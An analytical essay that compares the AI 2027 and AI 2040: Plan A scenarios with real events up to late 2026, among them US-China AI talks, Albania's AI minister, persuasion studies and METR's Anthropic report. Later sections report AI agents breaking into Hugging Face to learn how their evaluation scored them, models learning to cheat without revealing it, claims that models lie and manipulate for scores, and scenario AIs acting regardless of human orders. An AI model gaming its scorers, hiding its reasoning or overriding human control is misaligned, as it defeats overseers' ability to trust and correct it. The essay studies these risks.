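Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan explains in detail how to watch and destroy data centres but not how to settle a disagreement. It quotes an episode set in 2031, in which a Chinese company finds a way for AIs to learn on the job, which American regulators consider dangerous and Chinese regulators do not. The president telephones Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the Americans accept it too. In general, countries ban whatever a majority, weighted by bargaining power, considers unsafe. The critique asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis".

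A member of the team replied that they had debated how much structure to propose, that openness and mutual deterrence would improve on the status quo even without that structure, and that they would welcome a better scheme. This is reasonable for a first draft, but the missing procedure matters more because of what comes later. After ten years of settling disputes by threat, the two governments would have no shared body to write the rules for the AIs in 2040 and no practice in accepting a ruling that went against them.

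The critic's other main objection is that inspectors could read nearly everything that passes through the licensed data centres, which by then would carry most business and politics. The plan lets consumers use some AI without the company keeping a record. But the critic calculates that it caps the fully protected part of this use at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, a standard AI chip, while up to 100 billion, a million times as many, could run without such protection. The team member answered that the other proposed plans would be worse for privacy, because fewer companies and countries would have strong AI, and that Plan A would still work with a much larger private share.

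Another comment on the same page raises the more general problem that any plan to avoid concentrated power has a near copy that leaves out the protections and gives the power to whoever carries out the plan. The negotiating governments would always prefer the copy. Washington and Beijing could agree to share chips and inspections, for example, and quietly drop the private accounts. The team's best defence is that its protections partly support the deal itself. Each government needs the other's research to be open so that it can catch cheating, which gives it a selfish reason to keep that part, but it has no such reason to protect its own citizens' privacy.

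### Plan A and the Oversight Committee

The committee in *AI 2027* is the team's best guess at what a hurried government would do, not a recommendation, and Plan A reverses most of its choices.

| | Slowdown ending of *AI 2027* | *AI 2040: Plan A* |
|---|---|---|
| Time to superintelligence | Until April 2028 | Until about 2040 |
| Leading AI projects | One in the United States, one in China | Several companies in several countries |
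| Who can see how the AI is trained | Committee members, their staff and some researchers | Anyone |
| Who writes the AI's rules | The full committee | Each country, or its companies and citizens |
| What the public can use | A weaker model with secret instructions | The best models, under inspection |
| What stops a president from seizing power | Colleagues who can read the logs and tell the press | Public scrutiny and rival AIs, then an AI that can refuse him |
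| How the treaty holds | A jointly built AI enforces terms that Beijing doesn't know | Inspections and mutual threats, then AIs |
| How people can undo it | Members give up power, perhaps under pressure from Congress | They can extend the pause until the handover; after that it is unclear |

The greatest improvement from publishing training methods is that more people could object. The committee's three rules protect a dozen people from one another, whereas published methods would let a rival company, a newspaper or a foreign government find a secret loyalty. If outsiders could see every training run, the company head with the helpful-only AI could no longer rely on three or four obedient employees. He would have to hide his changes from thousands of people looking for them.

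But an American president could turn Plan A into something like the committee without breaking the treaty. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement was surprised that the government never takes over the AI companies in the scenario, since the Defense Production Act might allow it and voters who feared the companies might approve. The merger in *AI 2027* relies on the same law. A takeover would put the companies meant to check one another under one owner, in a single American project. China would still have its own AI but would have little interest in defending American elections.

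The two scenarios' endings are also more alike than the table suggests. In *AI 2027*, Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 divide up space in a negotiation that most people never hear about. In Plan A, the countries' AIs settle their differences by what Astral Codex Ten calls "incomprehensible economic bargaining among themselves". Under Plan A, everyone would at least know about the bargaining, and each side would have had ten years to check its own AI. DeepCent-2 probably could not have deceived Beijing under those conditions. But Chinese and American officials would still have to ask the AIs that made the bargain whether it was a good one.

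## What events since publication show about the scenarios' steps

Most of the scenarios' dates are still in the future. In *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee first meets in October 2027, and in Laine's scenario the disputes over keeping a human "in the loop" come at the end of the decade. Events up to late November 2026 can therefore confirm or contradict only the early steps.

### Pace

In early 2026, AI Futures Project checked its own scenario's forecasts for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) scores each numerical prediction for pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario had its leading company reach $500 billion in June, and OpenAI got there by October, so a rise predicted to take two months took about six, roughly a third of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue ran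 slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion. The forecast did worst on a test of fixing real software bugs, where the best score was supposed to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%.

The team averaged the scores by category and got between 58% and 66%, which it reported as roughly 65%. Averaging the 15 predictions individually would have given 75%, but the team preferred the lower figure because seven of them concern computing power, and it was much less sure how capable a given amount of computing power would make the models. Measured progress also depends on the baseline. The length of coding task that models can usually finish was growing at 1.04 times the pace in the team's April 2025 forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in its published graph, which contained an error.

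In August 2026, the AI Futures Project repeated the comparison and estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. At 75% of the scenario's speed, a company would have an "automated coder" by mid-2027, meaning an AI it would rather keep than all its human software engineers.

METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up came from using AI in the research. Both figures are uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one, and its estimate was only 1.4 times when it counted every developer's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR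 Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes Kokotajlo and Lifland as saying that, if METR is right, AI is speeding up AI research five months earlier than in the scenario. Lifland had expected an AI that could take over AI research around 2030, and he now expects it in 2027. Zvi, who is himself concerned about AI, thinks this is less likely than not and worries that some people are overreacting. Lifland's forecast moved three years largely because of one report, so it could move back just as quickly, especially as Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

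The best-known sceptics, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, could accept most of these measurements. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that inventing a method, building products with it and adopting them are separate processes. Adoption often takes decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned them around it. This is a serious objection to a story in which AI runs much of a government within a year of becoming superintelligent. METR measured how fast models improve on tasks that are easy to check, which reveals little about how fast a tax office could start using them.

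Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasters as a whole overestimated progress in 2025. It adds that people who expect the same test scores may still disagree about when AI will match humans, because they differ on how much the scores mean.

In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, another sceptic predicts that "nothing particularly scary happens" by the end of that year and that AI is still not meaningfully improving itself. The first prediction already looks doubtful, because in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Whether the second holds depends on what counts as "meaningfully", since people still direct the research at Anthropic.

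AI has progressed at roughly the pace the scenarios described, though months behind their dates. The leap to superintelligence and its rapid spread through government remain untested.

### State control of the leading companies

The attack on Hugging Face was a crisis a little like the one that leads to the committee in *AI 2027*, but the American government responded much more weakly. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the administration has encouraged companies to police themselves.

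Five days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". The administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group, alongside the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a Pentagon technology official and the head of the federal personnel office. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Engadget's *Trump announces an AI czar for his newly created 'Super Intelligence Force'*. They have 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. They will also consider how the government could use its existing powers to respond better to AI incidents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high".

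In the scenario, the committee's rules would hinder a chief executive who wanted to rewrite his company's Spec so that its models obeyed him before anyone else. In late 2026, the company's auditor or board might object to such a change, but Clayton's group would learn of it only if someone told it, and could then only make a recommendation to the president. The group has no company executives as members and no say over what any AI's rules contain.

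The government would also find AI companies harder to control than in the story, where OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals. The AI Futures Project put the real gap at zero to two months. An official who wanted to control "the leading AI" would have to supervise several companies, and it isn't obvious which of them would be the buyer in a forced merger.

METR's report also shows how much a company can keep to itself even when it invites outsiders in. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, but he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His argument poses a difficulty for *AI 2040: Plan A*, which would have companies publish their training methods. The plan would make such a roadmap less dangerous by capping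 how capable anyone's AI may be, but the cap would have to come first, and neither Congress nor the White House has adopted one. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and set up government oversight, according to TMZ's *President Donald Trump Reveals Super Intelligence Force Staff* (2026).

In *AI 2027*, the first government to act is China's, which by mid-2026 is pulling the country's AI companies into one national project. The AI Futures Project counts this as a miss because outsiders would probably have heard about it by now, though the team says it has no special knowledge of China. Chinese models are about seven months behind the best American ones, close to the six-month gap in the story.

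Events so far contradict the Chinese step and have not tested the American committee. 2026 has been closer to Laine's version, in which officials hear that something important has happened but never decide what role AI should have.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would use it to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping "human judgment firmly in command", and to warn each other directly of serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

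Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first speaks of "any military decisions" and then, in the same interview, only of major operations. The first description might cover a drone that shoots down another drone over the South China Sea, while the second might not. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) carries a Chinese account in which Xi says more generally that AI must always remain under human control.

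"Involved" is also a vague word. A human is involved even if an AI draws up a strike plan and a general approves it after four seconds, much as Laine's insurance manager is involved in each of her 2,000 rejections.

The agreement is not a verified treaty. Neither government has offered to let inspectors count its chips or watch its data centres, and neither could easily tell if the other broke the rule about human involvement. The negotiators in *AI 2027* consider ways to check a deal before rejecting them, but in 2026 the two governments had not publicly considered any.

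The two governments were also in a dispute over chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in data centres abroad, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported friendly remarks but no major breakthrough. Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global rules that might hold back AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

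The agreement is a step away from the scenarios' endings. Consensus-1 enforces the fictional treaty regardless of human orders, and Davidson suggested making Plan A's threats credible by letting AIs bomb data centres without asking anyone. Both would break a rule that no major operation may start without a human being. Plan A's AI can refuse to launch missiles, which might be compatible with the rule because the rule restricts starting an attack and doesn't mention stopping one.

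In the scenario, diplomats begin serious talks around the end of 2027. Real talks began earlier, which bears out that step, but a treaty that each side can check is still untested.

### Officials who use AI

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, put an AI system called Diella in his cabinet and gave it responsibility for public procurement. He said it would free government contracts from corruption. Diella had started that January as an assistant on the government's online portal, helping people obtain official documents. Decisions on awarding contracts were to pass to it step by step.

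Under Albanian law, a minister is expected to be a person, so the president's decree made Prime Minister Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, the AI system that was given the title of minister. This is a better arrangement than the ceremony suggested, because a company that lost a contract unfairly would know whom to blame, though it might still struggle to find out why it lost.

In December 2025, a court put the director of the state agency that had developed Diella and her deputy under house arrest while prosecutors investigated rigged tenders. The accusations were about people, not the software, but they show a weakness in Rama's idea. If an official writes a tender for 500 computers and requires a feature that only his cousin's firm can supply, an AI that correctly compares every bid with the requirements will still choose that firm.

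The United States has a clearer record of what an AI recommended. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported in June 2025 that an engineer from Elon Musk's cost-cutting team had used an AI model to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The program read only about the first 2,500 words of each contract. It valued about 1,100 of them at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The department had by then cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts, and its spokesman said that staff had reviewed them. If so, the AI was an adviser and the department was responsible for the result. But the reviewers started from an unreliable list, and anyone checking 2,000 contracts in a hurry would probably trust it too much.

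Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, has used AI for advice less formally. He said in August 2025 that he quite often asked ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion. Critics objected that nobody had voted for ChatGPT. His use matches the start of the process Shulman describes, when AI is only one of several sources of advice for leaders.

In the scenarios, an AI earns trust through a long record of being right, and officials then hand over more work. These cases reversed that order. In Albania an AI received a title before it had a record, and in Washington somebody used the program before anyone knew how well it worked. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that careless early use tends to make institutions slower to adopt the next system. Events so far bear out the modest use of AI for advice and paperwork, but they have not tested dependence, in which a government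 can no longer do without AI.

### Neutral advice

Shulman's honest advisers and the equal access rule in *AI 2027* only work if an AI can inform people without steering them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), led by Kobi Hackenburg of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, tested how well AI can steer people's political views. In three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, chatbots running on 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues, and the researchers compared people's views with those of a control group.

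Extra training for persuasion raised the effect by up to 51%, and different instructions raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference. Packing the conversation with facts and figures worked best, though many of these were wrong, and the changes that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. More than a third of the effect remained a month later.

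In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed this with a preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. AI was more persuasive than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donations are stronger evidence of persuasion than people telling a researcher that they have changed their minds, because donors give something up. But giving to a charity is a smaller step than changing a vote, and other researchers have not yet repeated the work.

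In these experiments, somebody told the AI which side to argue for. The results therefore measure how well a company or a ruling party could use an AI to persuade people, not whether ordinary assistants do so unasked. If both parties in an election had the same persuasive AI, the effects might largely cancel out. The danger is greater when there is only one public assistant and its owner has secretly told it to improve people's opinion of something, as OpenBrain does in the story.

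If the most persuasive models get more facts wrong, the watchdogs that Shulman imagines could catch them by checking their claims, as Hackenburg's team did for more than 450,000 claims. An adviser that persuaded people with carefully selected true facts would be much harder to catch. For example, it could give a minister accurate arguments for a reactor and leave out the arguments against it, and a check of its claims would find nothing false.

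Events since publication have borne out the fear that AI can out-argue people, but they haven't tested the hope that a widely used AI will stay neutral when its owner would benefit from bias.

### Checking what an AI wants

The hopeful ending of *AI 2027* depends on researchers reading an AI's reasoning and spotting a plot before the AI carries it out. Some evidence already supported their main rule, which is never to reward a model for nice-looking thoughts. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI found that a model's written reasoning often revealed that it was cheating on a task. When they penalised the model for thinking about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it.

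The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed that readable reasoning can help explain what AI agents did and why. METR studied the agents' writing and reasoning, and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the evaluation scored them. But people read this reasoning after the attack, whereas the researchers in the story read Safer-1's in time to stop it. The attack ended on 13 July, and OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

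Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, draws a gloomier conclusion. Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, though he was speaking for himself. He argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. He adds that penalties sometimes teach the models to cheat more cleverly, and that no available remedy is reliable yet. He thinks the attack followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles or aim for full control.

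An agent that wants to see how its scorer works is uncomfortably close to how Agent-4 goes wrong in AI 2027, although its aim is narrow and Agent-4 has a long-term plan to hand power to its successor. AI 2027 guessed in early 2025 that training would push models in this direction, and so far it has.

The story's good news, that a model is aligned, is harder to grade. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that this is "a claim, not a measurement", and that nobody can score it like a test result until something goes wrong. Weak security makes grading harder still, because a model that can break into the computers that test it can change the result. The AI Futures Project judged in August that Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against current AI agents.

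Training has since gone wrong in the way the scenario describes, though in a milder form. The scenario's account of how researchers fix the problem and confirm the fix is untested, and every scenario in which an aligned AI governs depends on researchers being able to do both.
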